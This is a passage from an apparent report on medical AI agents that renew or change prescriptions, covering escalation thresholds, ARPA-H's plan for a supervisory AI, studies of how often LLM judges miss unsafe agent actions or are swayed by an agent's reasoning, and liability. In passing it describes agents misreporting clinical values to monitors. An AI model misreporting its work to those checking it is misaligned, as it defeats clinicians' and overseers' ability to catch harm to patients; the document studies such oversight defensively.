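Fixed triggers also catch sudden dangers better than slow ones. In its discussion of psychological safety, *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) argues that monitoring of language models concentrates on acute harms such as suicide and self-harm, partly because these are visible and expose developers to legal risk. It recommends following patients over time, as supervisors of human therapists do. Similarly, a blood pressure trigger set at 180 would miss a rise from 138 to 152 over six months.

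Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human too, and they may know things the agent doesn't. The woman on lisinopril remembers nearly fainting on a higher dose, even if that isn't in her record. The agent shouldn't be able to refuse her request or talk her out of it. But a patient who feels well has no reason to ask, so requests can only supplement the other rules.

When an agent hands over a case, someone also has to be available to take it. Brodeur and colleagues describe two examples. Hippocratic AI's agents do low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand over to nurses. Therabot, a mental health chatbot, has human monitors who contact patients after an inappropriate reply or a safety concern. The handover also has to match the urgency of the case, since someone with chest pain at midnight needs an ambulance and can't wait until Monday. The staff who receive cases need enough capacity to keep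 up with them. If an agent escalates 300 cases a day to a clinic that can handle 240, the backlog grows by 60 cases a day.

### Setting a confidence threshold

A confidence threshold can catch cases that nobody wrote a trigger for. The system gives each decision a score between 0 and 1, and any case that scores below the threshold goes to a clinician. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 requests. The agent would get 40 of them wrong if it handled them all.

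| Threshold | Cases the agent keeps | Wrong among those kept | Cases for clinicians | Clinician time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 17 (2.0%) | 150 | 25 hours |
| 0.90 | 700 | 8 (1.1%) | 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.95 | 500 | 3 (0.6%) | 500 | 83 hours |

Each increase in the threshold achieves less than the one before. Escalating the first 150 cases removes 23 of the agent's errors, or about one for every six or seven cases. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 removes only five more and sends clinicians another 200 cases.

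The errors disappear only if clinicians get the escalated cases right. If they received the agent's drafts and caught a third of the errors, about 15 of the first 23 would still reach patients. Sending the clinician the evidence and an open question would be safer than sending an order ready to sign. Reviewers may also be more alert to these cases, because 15% of them contain an error, compared with 4% of all requests.

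The threshold should depend on the treatment and on who would take over. A simple rule is to escalate if:

(chance the agent is wrong − chance the clinician is wrong) × harm of an error > harm of the delay

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong about a case and the clinician a 6% chance. Escalating the case is then worthwhile if an error would do more than 25 times as much harm as the delay, which is likely for a change in warfarin and unlikely for an antihistamine. If the case is equally hard for both, escalating it gains nothing unless the clinician can learn something new, for example by examining the patient.

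Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to medical images. Their system learned from past cases when to rely on an AI's score and when to defer to clinicians. In a retrospective test on mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. This approach is harder to apply to prescribing because there is often no equivalent of a biopsy to show later who was right.

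### Whether models know when to defer

A model's confidence score can mislead even when it is accurate on average. A well-calibrated model is right in, for example, 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9. But an agent could meet that standard while being nearly always right about statins and often wrong about spironolactone. The score also reflects only the information the model has been given. The agent may correctly conclude, with 97% confidence, that the woman's record supports 20 milligrams of lisinopril, but the record leaves out her near-faint.

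Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models decline to answer when they lack information. They took multiple-choice questions for medical students and doctors, had GPT-4.1-mini remove details needed for the answer, and added an option to abstain. Human annotators considered abstaining the right choice for 78% of a sample of these questions. The models abstained on only 13% of those questions, and 71% of their abstentions were right. These percentages would fit a sample of just 49 questions with seven abstentions, so they are rough estimates.

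Larger models weren't consistently better at abstaining. Qwen models abstained slightly less often when they reasoned before answering, even though their accuracy rose a little. Adding the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty more than removing key facts did. Developers should therefore give an agent an explicit way to hand over a case, alongside its tools for renewing or changing a prescription. The study included GPT-4.1, which is well behind the models of late 2026, and it used exam questions, whereas an agent in a conversation can ask for the missing fact. Current agents may do better, but a hospital would need to test this by removing facts from its own cases.

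Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers. Researchers first run the model on questions with known answers and find a cut-off that keeps the right answer on the list at least 90% of the time. Suppose the cut-off is a probability of 0.15. If the model gives "raise the dose" 0.70, "keep the dose" 0.20 and "stop the drug" 0.10, two answers stay on the list and the agent should hand the case to a human. If only one stays, the agent could go ahead, though that answer can still be wrong. The 90% figure is an average, and it holds only if new patients resemble the cases used to set the cut-off.

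### ADVOCATE's two agents

An agent that often fails to detect when it is uncertain needs an outside check. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding an attempt to use another AI system as that check. Its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes a patient-facing agent for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. A clinician would prescribe the agent, and the patient could contact it at any hour. It would use health records and data from wearable devices to suggest diagnoses and treatments. It could also change existing prescriptions by itself, including those for high blood pressure and heart failure.

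The supervisory agent would check the patient's messages and the first agent's outputs. It has to assess the risk of acting or failing to act, how urgent the patient's condition is, whether the output is accurate, and how uncertain the reasoning behind it is. It would then let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the first agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisor must trigger a hard stop and move the first agent to a safe mode. It must also keep audit logs, track changes in clinical guidelines and supply de-identified data to regulators. ARPA-H also wants it to work with other agents and for other diseases.

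ARPA-H says it wants to move beyond having clinicians approve outputs before treatment. However, participating health systems must still require a clinician's approval in high-risk scenarios, so the programme would require prior approval in fewer cases.

The programme lasts 39 months. Teams build prototypes in the first year and prepare them for the FDA in the second. An outside evaluator tests the prototypes with synthetic patients from month nine and with people from month 21, comparing the heart agent with cardiologists. ARPA-H can drop teams after each round. In the last 15 months, health systems will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and compare outcomes such as hospital admissions, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. These trials can show whether the whole arrangement helps patients, but measuring what the supervisor adds would also require a group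 whose clinicians approve the agent's actions in the usual way.

The heart agent needs FDA authorisation as a medical device, while the supervisor would seek FDA qualification as a tool for evaluating devices. The call for proposals sets these targets, among others:

| Target | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Heart agent's serious error rate | Below 5% | Below 3% |
| Heart agent's triage is appropriate | Above 85% | Above 95% |
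| Supervisor can tell whether the agent is accurate | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisor can judge urgency and the risk of intervening | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Supervisor's response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

The accuracy target is weaker than it looks. Suppose the heart agent makes a serious error in 300 of 10,000 actions (3%). A supervisor that approved everything would classify 97% of the actions correctly but catch none of the errors. A supervisor that caught 95% of the errors and passed 95% of the other actions would stop 285 errors, miss 15 and hold up 485 actions unnecessarily. ARPA-H doesn't set separate targets for missed errors and false alarms. The outside evaluator, which is helping to refine the measures, should add them.

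### The teams chosen in 2026

In September 2026, ARPA-H chose Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc to build competing heart agents, and Stanford University to build the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the trials, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the outside evaluator. The programme's total budget is $62.7 million. The teams building heart agents must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts. Only one supervisor is in development, so ARPA-H has no other to compare it with or fall back on.

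Two of the heart agents already have a form of supervision built in. Atman uses a language model to talk to patients and interpret records, but a separate rule-based engine makes the clinical decisions, as Hodson (2026) reports in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*. The engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and records the logic behind each recommendation. In UpDoc's design, a rules system built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols. Such rules give consistent answers that a cardiologist can inspect. But the system can still act on a wrong fact, for instance if the language model overlooks a potassium supplement the patient mentioned.

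Stanford's supervisor, STEWARD, has $14.9 million in funding, according to *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026). It first compares the patient and the recommendation with clinical trial data, or with past decisions and guidelines where no trial data exist. It then verifies details such as the patient's history, the dose and any drug interactions. Finally, it examines the agent's reasoning and treatment decision in depth. According to ARPA-H, each stage uses more computing power than the last. If only suspicious cases reach the last stage, a wrong prescription that looks ordinary may never be examined in depth.

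Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, told Vuong that a patient often has several acceptable treatments, so STEWARD looks for the smaller number of wrong ones. His colleague Akshay Chaudhari argues that criticising work is usually easier than creating it. Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, expects the supervisor to be the harder of the two systems to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Chaudhari is probably right about a tenfold overdose, which is easy to recognise, but he may be too optimistic about omissions, which AI checkers of clinical notes often missed.

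### How well AI monitors perform

The most relevant test of AI monitors comes from *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026). The test used correctly completed tasks in a simulated health record and 416 faulty copies of them, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high, an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. The table shows their average results when they were told to check each step.

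| Information given to the judges | Correct runs wrongly flagged | Most dangerous errors missed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | 21% | −0.01 |
| The above and the agent's actions | 39% | 0% | 0.46 |
| The above and the record system's responses | 7% | 3% | 0.81 |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 6% | 6% | 0.81 |

Discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the judges flagged minus the share of matching correct runs that they flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores 0. The column covers only errors that left the final answer unchanged. Judges who saw only the final answer could not detect these errors.

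Giving judges access to the record's actual responses had the largest effect on false alarms. Seeing the agent's reasoning added little, and it made judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a clinical value. A monitor should therefore get the potassium result from the record rather than rely on the agent's account.

As a judge, MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, did worse than the general version of the same size and was the only model to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, but the language models and a stricter checker based on simple rules together detected 97% of the inserted errors.

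That figure is encouraging, but it comes from favourable conditions. The correct runs had to pass a rule-based checker to enter the study, so the study doesn't measure how often such rules would block acceptable orders in practice. Only 12 of the inserted errors were in the most dangerous category, and no clinician had reviewed the severity ratings. The judges were open-weight models, and stronger models may do better.

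False alarms can be much more common with other monitors. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared an AI safety judge with physicians who rated the same answers. In one set of 120 answers, the judge labelled 44% unsafe, while most of the physicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. In another set, it flagged all seven answers that the physicians called unsafe, but only 21% of its warnings were correct. A second AI judge rarely raised false alarms, but its set contained just one unsafe answer, so its miss rate is unknown. The first judge might be useful for choosing which cases to audit. If it could block prescriptions, many patients would wait for treatments they should have.

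Human reviewers can fail too. In the same study, the researchers excluded one physician's ratings from part of the work because that physician had called 87.8% of answers unsafe and given nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 items. An AI monitor at least doesn't get tired, and it can check every case as it happens. A clinic that now audits 5% of its renewals could have software screen the other 95%. Even an imperfect monitor would add protection there, as long as the clinic kept the human audit.

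### Shared blind spots

Two AI systems can miss the same error. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that a second check helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. They cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are harder for everyone to handle correctly.

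Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure this overlap before it adopts a tool, by having clinicians and the model assess the same cases separately and counting how often both are wrong. In their worked example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

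The same calculation works for an agent and its supervisor, but it takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. For two AI systems, evaluators could get an answer faster by planting errors, because they can run thousands of faulty orders through both without involving a patient.

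Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may make the same mistakes. The FDA has given Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The project covers a million exams, which should be enough to measure how often the models make the same mistake. Amoei and colleagues cite research on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from those of other models. A clinician who catches only a third of an agent's errors may therefore still catch some that every AI judge misses.

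### What independence would require

ARPA-H recognises the problem and asks for the supervisor's model to be developed and trained separately, and for the two agents to stay technically independent. But it also requires the teams to pool data and integrate their work into one product. It excludes proposals to build a new foundation model from scratch, so both sides will adapt existing models and could choose the same one.

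The organisations are also connected. OpenAI is a partner in Stanford's project, and UpDoc (2026) announced that OpenAI had also joined the initiative to develop its heart agent. Stanford Health Care is one of the health systems deploying UpDoc's platform, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* These connections don't show that the supervisor will favour UpDoc or use the same model, but ARPA-H should still publish which models each system uses and any financial ties between the teams. The outside evaluator should also test whether STEWARD is more lenient with one company's agent.

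Independence also depends on what the supervisor sees first. In a later analysis of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first. A supervisor that starts from the agent's conclusion could be swayed in the same way. For high-risk drugs, the supervisor could first read the record and list the acceptable options and necessary tests, then look at what the agent proposed. This would take more computing time, but a delay of a few minutes is acceptable for a change in lisinopril.

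ARPA-H hopes its supervisory AI tool will become the industry standard. A shared tool would give small clinics monitoring they couldn't build themselves and let regulators compare results across sites. But if it failed to recognise a dangerous drug combination, every hospital using it would have the same gap. Simple dose and laboratory rules in each hospital's own record system would limit the damage.

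AI supervision may also leave nobody clearly accountable for a decision. If an agent prescribes a drug and a supervising AI lets the prescription through, no person may have seen the case. The agent's maker could blame the supervising AI, and that AI's maker could blame the hospital's threshold. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) says governance must establish which actions need approval and who is accountable when an action causes harm.

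A hospital can close part of this gap by naming a clinician who sets the supervisor's thresholds, reviews the errors it missed and its false alarms each week, and has the authority to pause either system. That clinician would answer for how the hospital runs the supervisor, much as medical staff answer for a standing order, but couldn't claim to have judged each patient's prescription. Amoei and colleagues would also require a new audit after any significant update.

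## Medical systems that already act without sign-off

Some medical software already gives patients results or changes their doses without a clinician approving each case. Such systems screen for diabetic eye disease in American clinics, can report normal chest X-rays in parts of Europe, and adjust insulin every few minutes for people with diabetes. None of them needs a language model, and each does a much smaller job than an agent that renews prescriptions. But researchers have measured how often these systems go wrong, which nobody has yet done well for such agents.

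### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. More than half miss the recommended yearly exam, even in rich countries, according to Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. With autonomous screening, a staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and software decides during the visit whether the patient has more than mild disease. The clinic refers patients who do to an eye specialist, and the others come back for their next routine test. No doctor checks the photographs first, but according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the software only decides who needs a specialist and doesn't make the final diagnosis.

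The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018, although it had missed about one in eight cases of diabetic retinopathy in its trial. The trial enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that IDx-DR detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

AEYE-DS, a newer system, did slightly better than IDx-DR in the largest of three studies by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues. The reported percentages imply that it found 53 of 57 cases and wrongly flagged 35 of 405 people without the disease, so about two in five of the patients it flagged didn't have it. With only 57 cases, the true detection rate could be from 83% to 97%, so the study doesn't establish that AEYE-DS is better than IDx-DR. Staff of the system's maker co-wrote the report.

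These systems handle uncertainty mainly by rejecting poor photographs. In the AEYE-DS studies, operators with no experience of retinal imaging had three attempts to take a usable photograph. If those failed, they used drops to widen the patient's pupils and had three more. After six failures the software gave no result, which happened to fewer than 1% of patients. A clear photograph always gets a positive or negative result, however close the decision. The studies also excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, who need a specialist anyway.

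*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence measures accuracy, not whether patients keep their sight. The best evidence of a practical benefit is ACCESS, a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues in young people with diabetes. All of those offered AI screening at their diabetes appointment completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye clinic. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also cites a test in which another system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral across 30,405 English screening episodes.

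Few Americans get these tests, though. IDx-DR's maker says more than 1,000 clinics use it, while Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who have a competing product, say that IDx-DR and EyeArt together account for less than 0.1% of American screenings. Both figures could be right, because if 20 million people have an exam each year, 0.1% is 20,000, or about 20 per clinic. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues attribute the low use to slow imaging and the need to dilate the pupils of about a quarter of IDx-DR's patients.

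### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink looks for chest X-rays that are almost certainly normal and removes them from the radiologist's list. It doesn't have to name a disease, and a radiologist reads all the other X-rays, including any uncertain cases. The imaging company Sectra (2026) acquired ChestLink and its developer, Oxipit, in April.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested software on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists set the correct answers. The software wrongly cleared 10 of 1,100 abnormal films, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. The original hospital reports had missed 27.7% of abnormal films and 6.5% of critical ones, although a working radiologist may leave out a harmless old scar that a research panel would count.

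That caution limits the benefit, because the software cleared only 120 of 429 normal films, or 7.8% of all the films in the study. It detected 99.1% of abnormal films, but most of the patients had abnormal films, so 10 of the 130 it cleared (7.7%) were still abnormal. In a clinic that mostly X-rays healthy people, a far smaller share of the cleared films would be abnormal.

Results vary much more between studies than that one suggests. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of such software and found an average detection rate of 97.8%, but rates in individual studies ranged from 66.7% to 99.9%. Only two studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated five as having a high risk of bias, including the Danish one. Their conclusion that the technology is ready for clinical use relies on a Moscow study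 of 575,549 films with no false alarms, which Vasilev also led.

European certification hasn't led to much autonomous use. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found it could clear 15–20% of them with 99.9% sensitivity, according to a case study from Oxipit. The hospital takes 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each takes a doctor three to four minutes, so this would free roughly 170 to 310 hours a year. But a physician still validates every result, because the hospital understands the law to require it. British rules also require a human to sign each report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). The clearest example of routine use is a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, which uses ChestLink in check-ups of employees and drivers so that healthy people can go home quickly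 (AuntMinnieEurope, *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*).

Breast screening may follow. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certification for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, in The Next Web, reports that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal by the company's count. *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, in AuntMinnieEurope, reports that the system sets a separate cut-off for each site and watches for changes in the X-ray equipment. This is sensible because a new machine can change the images enough to alter the error rate.

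### Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin system uses software to adjust a pump in response to glucose readings. Because it changes treatment directly, it is a closer precedent for a prescribing agent. A clinician prescribes the system and sets it up, and most systems still rely on the user to enter meals, but nobody approves the hundreds of adjustments the software makes each day.

Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to use either Control-IQ, which is such a system, or a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Over six months, Control-IQ users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, an increase of about two and a half hours a day, while the other group's stayed at 59%. No one in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, after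 a fault in the equipment that delivers insulin under the skin.

Another system, the iLet, goes further: it needs only the user's weight to start, then works out every dose, and its only adjustable dosing setting is the glucose target. In a 13-week trial in 2022, average glucose improved more with the iLet than with usual care. Severe low glucose was somewhat more frequent with the iLet (17.7 episodes per 100 person-years, against 10.8). This difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

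These pumps, which return to a fallback rate if the sensor fails, are now ordinary treatment. The FDA approved the first in 2016, and England's health service began a five-year rollout in 2024.

d-Nav is a handheld device that recommends each insulin dose for people with type 2 diabetes and revises its recommendations as glucose readings come in. Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) tested it in 181 people, who all had the same support from clinicians. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 1.0 percentage point with the device and 0.3 without it. Doctors normally make these changes at appointments weeks apart, so this is good evidence that software can safely adjust at least one drug between visits.

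### What makes autonomy workable

These systems all have narrow tasks. The eye software answers one question, and ChestLink only decides whether a film is clearly normal. Plesner, whose study favoured the software, said in RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* that AI identifies normal films well but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses."

Someone can also check the answer. Experts can grade the same photograph, and the next glucose reading shows whether a dose was too high. The makers define in advance who may use each system, so researchers can estimate an error rate for those people. Finally, each result leads to a fixed next step, such as a specialist visit, a radiologist's reading or another adjustment in five minutes. This step often limits the harm from a mistake. In eye screening, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary appointment,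 and the next test can catch a missed case.

The table applies these conditions to a renewal agent like Doctronic's and to the heart agents that ARPA-H is funding.

| Condition | Prescription renewals | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Partly. Each case ends in one decision, but every drug has its own dangers | No. The agent talks to patients, suggests diagnoses and changes several drugs |
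| Checkable answer | Partly. Physicians can judge each renewal, but harm may take months to appear | Partly. Weight, blood pressure and potassium show the effect of some changes |
| Defined population | Partly. Patients already take the drug but may have any mix of illnesses | Partly. The diagnosis is known, but many patients also have kidney disease or diabetes |
| Known error rate | No. The published results cover too few cases | No. Trials have yet to measure it |
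| Defined next step | Yes. The agent renews or refers | Partly. The right response ranges from waiting to calling an ambulance |

The renewal agent comes closer to meeting the conditions, and it could meet more of them with a shorter drug list. Nolla's acne pilot has such a list, limited to fixed topical treatments and excluding oral drugs (Mesko, 2026, *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*). Prescribing a skin cream for the first time may therefore suit autonomy better than renewing a blood thinner, even though renewals sound more routine.

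The risk from a heart failure agent depends on how many decisions it makes as well as how difficult they are. ARPA-H's second-year target allows serious errors in just under 3% of actions. If an agent took 20 actions a year for each patient, and errors were independent, a 3% rate would mean that about 46% of patients experienced at least one serious error that year. An eye test with a higher error rate can still be safer, because it makes one decision at a time and a specialist sees everyone it flags.

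Developers could avoid some of this by dividing the job. A heart agent could reasonably qualify to raise one drug in small steps on its own, with blood pressure and potassium checked after each, because that task is much like d-Nav's. Deciding whether new breathlessness comes from the heart, a chest infection or a clot in the lung is a different kind of task, so the agent would still hand those patients to a clinician.

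### What developers and clinicians reported in 2025

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 participants between August and December 2025 and concluded that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical care. One participant described current systems as "0% autonomous", and another knew of none that would make a clinical judgement by itself.

This was wrong as a statement about all medical AI, since IDx-DR had been making referral decisions without a doctor for seven years. The participants probably had language-model agents in mind, and it was a fair description of those. They saw agents working in documentation, billing and insurance approvals, where mistakes seldom injure anyone directly. Of the successes they described, the closest to patient care was an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which cut a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician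 still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

Participants gave several reasons for keeping humans involved. One found that a group of agents, asked repeatedly which clinical trials a patient could join, sometimes answered four and sometimes none. Another pointed out that ordering a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, so an agent that only fills in forms doesn't get the patient one. Others said nobody knew which measurements mattered. A review that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite found that 83% of evaluations of agents measured technical performance and only 5% looked at behaviour over time.

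The sample leaned towards academic hospitals, technology companies and people with technical backgrounds. It included few front-line clinicians and largely lacked patients, regulators and hospital administrators. The study is better evidence of how people who build and study these systems saw them in late 2025 than of what patients would accept.

Newer results weaken the participants' doubts about ability. By April 2026, leading models working alone wrote better management plans than doctors who had help from GPT-5.4, and Utah had started its first prescribing pilot. But nobody has repeated the wheelchair or clinical-trial examples with current models, and the best agent in PhysicianBench still finished fewer than half of its long tasks. In December, physicians were probably still approving every prescription in the Utah pilots whose progress is public. The finding that a human stays in the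 loop therefore still largely held a year later for prescribing by language models. One participant thought this human role remPained necessary because society lacks a framework for letting "something that's sometimes wrong" work in high-stakes settings, and better scores on written cases don't provide that framework.

### The case for extending autonomy

Autonomy helps most where patients would otherwise get no care, as eye screening shows. If half of a clinic's patients with diabetes completed a perfect eye exam each year, a test that misses 13% of cases would find more disease once it reached 58% of patients. In the ACCESS trial, the autonomous test reached all patients, largely because they could have it during an existing appointment. Requiring a doctor's approval would have added a wait.

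Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the experiments closest to checking an agent's work, doctors corrected only about a third of planted errors, and the Danish hospital reports missed far more abnormal films than the software did. Requiring sign-off can therefore delay care without making it much safer. This argument is stronger for current models because a reviewer who knows less than the agent is more likely to replace a good decision with a worse one.

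Some supporters at PHTI's workshop wanted to start with low-risk patients, while others argued that people with complex illness and little access to care had the most to gain. Participants also noted that the public expects self-driving cars to be nearly perfect, not just better than human drivers, and may judge medical AI the same way. The FDA didn't require IDx-DR to be nearly perfect, and patients would have been worse off if it had.

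These arguments justify autonomy for a task only after someone has measured the system's errors and compared them with the care patients would otherwise get. There is usually time to catch a missed eye disease, but there may not be time to correct a wrongly renewed prescription for a blood thinner.

### The case for limits

A correct answer to a narrow question can still mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose chest X-ray is normal. The software would read the X-ray correctly, but the patient may still need a CT scan to look for cancer, and a radiologist who reads the request might say so. Prescription renewals have the same problem when the record leaves out a reason to stop the drug.

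Some of the missing information comes from physical examination. A doctor assessing heart failure presses the ankles to check for swelling, listens to the lungs and looks at the veins in the neck. An agent at home can use a scale, a blood pressure cuff and the patient's own account. These are enough for many small dose changes, but not for a patient who has suddenly become worse.

Rare harms are difficult to test for. Lisinopril occasionally causes angioedema, a swelling of the face and throat that can block breathing. A patient may mention only that her lip was puffy last week, and an agent that renewed her tablets could kill her. A pilot with a few hundred patients might never include such a case, so developers would have to write simulated cases, which can cover only the situations they think of.

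Removing the doctor also removes a way of finding reporting errors. Hospitals normally compare one radiologist's reading with another's, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the film. Nash and colleagues suggest sending radiologists a random sample of the films that AI has classified as normal. This would also keep the radiologists in practice, since people who see only abnormal films may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

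Updates can make the measured error rate out of date. PHTI's participants discussed validating a principle, such as safe medication adjustment, instead of each version of a model. A company that had proved its rules for raising doses could reuse them in later products. This works if the rules are in separate software that updates don't change. If the language model sets the dose, a new version may set a different one, so the company should have to test it again.

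### Limits that better models would leave in place

Better models could remove some of these limits. They may give more consistent answers, recognise a swollen lip as a warning sign, and refer more of the patients who need it. Researchers can test each of these abilities, and a hospital should relax its rules if the results are good enough.

Other limits come from missing information and the time it takes to gather evidence. A model can't read a blood test that nobody ordered or feel a swollen ankle through a phone, so connected records, home tests and a nurse's visit would help more than a smarter model. Showing that a serious error happens less than once in 10,000 renewals requires following a large number of patients closely.

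Accountability concerns what happens after an error. An agent that makes half as many mistakes as a doctor will still injure some patients, who will need an explanation, treatment and perhaps compensation. Mesko argues that liability must be clear before autonomous prescribing spreads. IDx-DR's maker accepted liability in its contracts, which is easier to price when the task is narrow and the error rate is known.

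Consent doesn't depend on accuracy either. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Those views may soften as people get used to the technology, and a patient with no doctor may answer differently from one who has a choice. Nash and colleagues propose labelling AI reports and letting patients opt out. That choice is real only if the clinic keeps enough doctors to see the patients who opt out. If opting out means a six-week wait for a blood pressure prescription, many patients will accept the agent because they need the tablets.

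## Who is responsible when a supervised agent causes harm

Suppose the woman taking lisinopril runs out of tablets and asks an agent to renew them. Two weeks earlier, a hospital clinic found that her kidneys had become much weaker and her potassium had risen to 5.9 millimoles per litre (the normal upper limit is about 5). The clinic sent the results to her usual doctor, who hasn't opened them. She doesn't know about them and tells the agent she feels fine. The agent, which has access to her pharmacy record but not her blood tests, renews the drug for 90 days. Three weeks later, her potassium is high enough to disturb her heartbeat. She collapses, breaks her hip and misses a year of work.

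This gap in the agent's information is realistic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists kidney results and new kidney disease among the facts that a dispensing record may not show. The physician may have signed the renewal before it went out, reviewed a sample of renewals that didn't include this one, or only been named on it as the prescriber. Under the revised Doctronic agreement, each group of drugs leaves the sign-off phase separately, after 250 filled prescriptions, so one physician could hold different roles for different drugs on the same day.

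James Hennessy, a health lawyer at Reed Smith, says there isn't enough case law yet to show how courts will handle such injuries, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026). For now, lawyers have to apply rules that courts developed for doctors, hospitals and manufactured goods.

### What the patient would have to prove

The woman could sue several parties at once. The details vary by state, but her main claims would look roughly like this.

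| Claim | What she must prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice, against the physician | The physician owed her care, fell below the standard of a reasonable physician, and so injured her | Experts disagree about how carefully physicians should check a routine renewal |
| Vicarious liability, against the physician's employer | An employee was negligent while doing the employer's work | Many telehealth physicians are contractors |
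| Negligence, against the hospital or practice itself | It chose, set up, staffed or monitored the agent carelessly | The evidence is in its internal records |
| Product liability, against the developer | A defective design or poor warning caused the injury | The court may not regard software as a product |

If the physician signed the renewal, the two sides would argue over whether a reasonable physician would have looked for a recent kidney test first. One side could quote the Utah Medical Licensing Board on the need to reassess patients at every refill, and the other could quote the state's memorandum on bulk refill approvals by covering doctors. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can still find it careless.

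She must also prove that the renewal caused the injury. Kidney disease alone isn't a reason to stop lisinopril, which protects the kidneys in many patients. Her expert would have to show that a careful doctor who saw a potassium of 5.9 would have paused the drug or repeated the test within days, and that this would probably have prevented the collapse. If she still had a month of old tablets at home, the defence could argue that she would have collapsed anyway. Her usual doctor, who left the result unread, may also be more to blame than the physician who signed the renewal.

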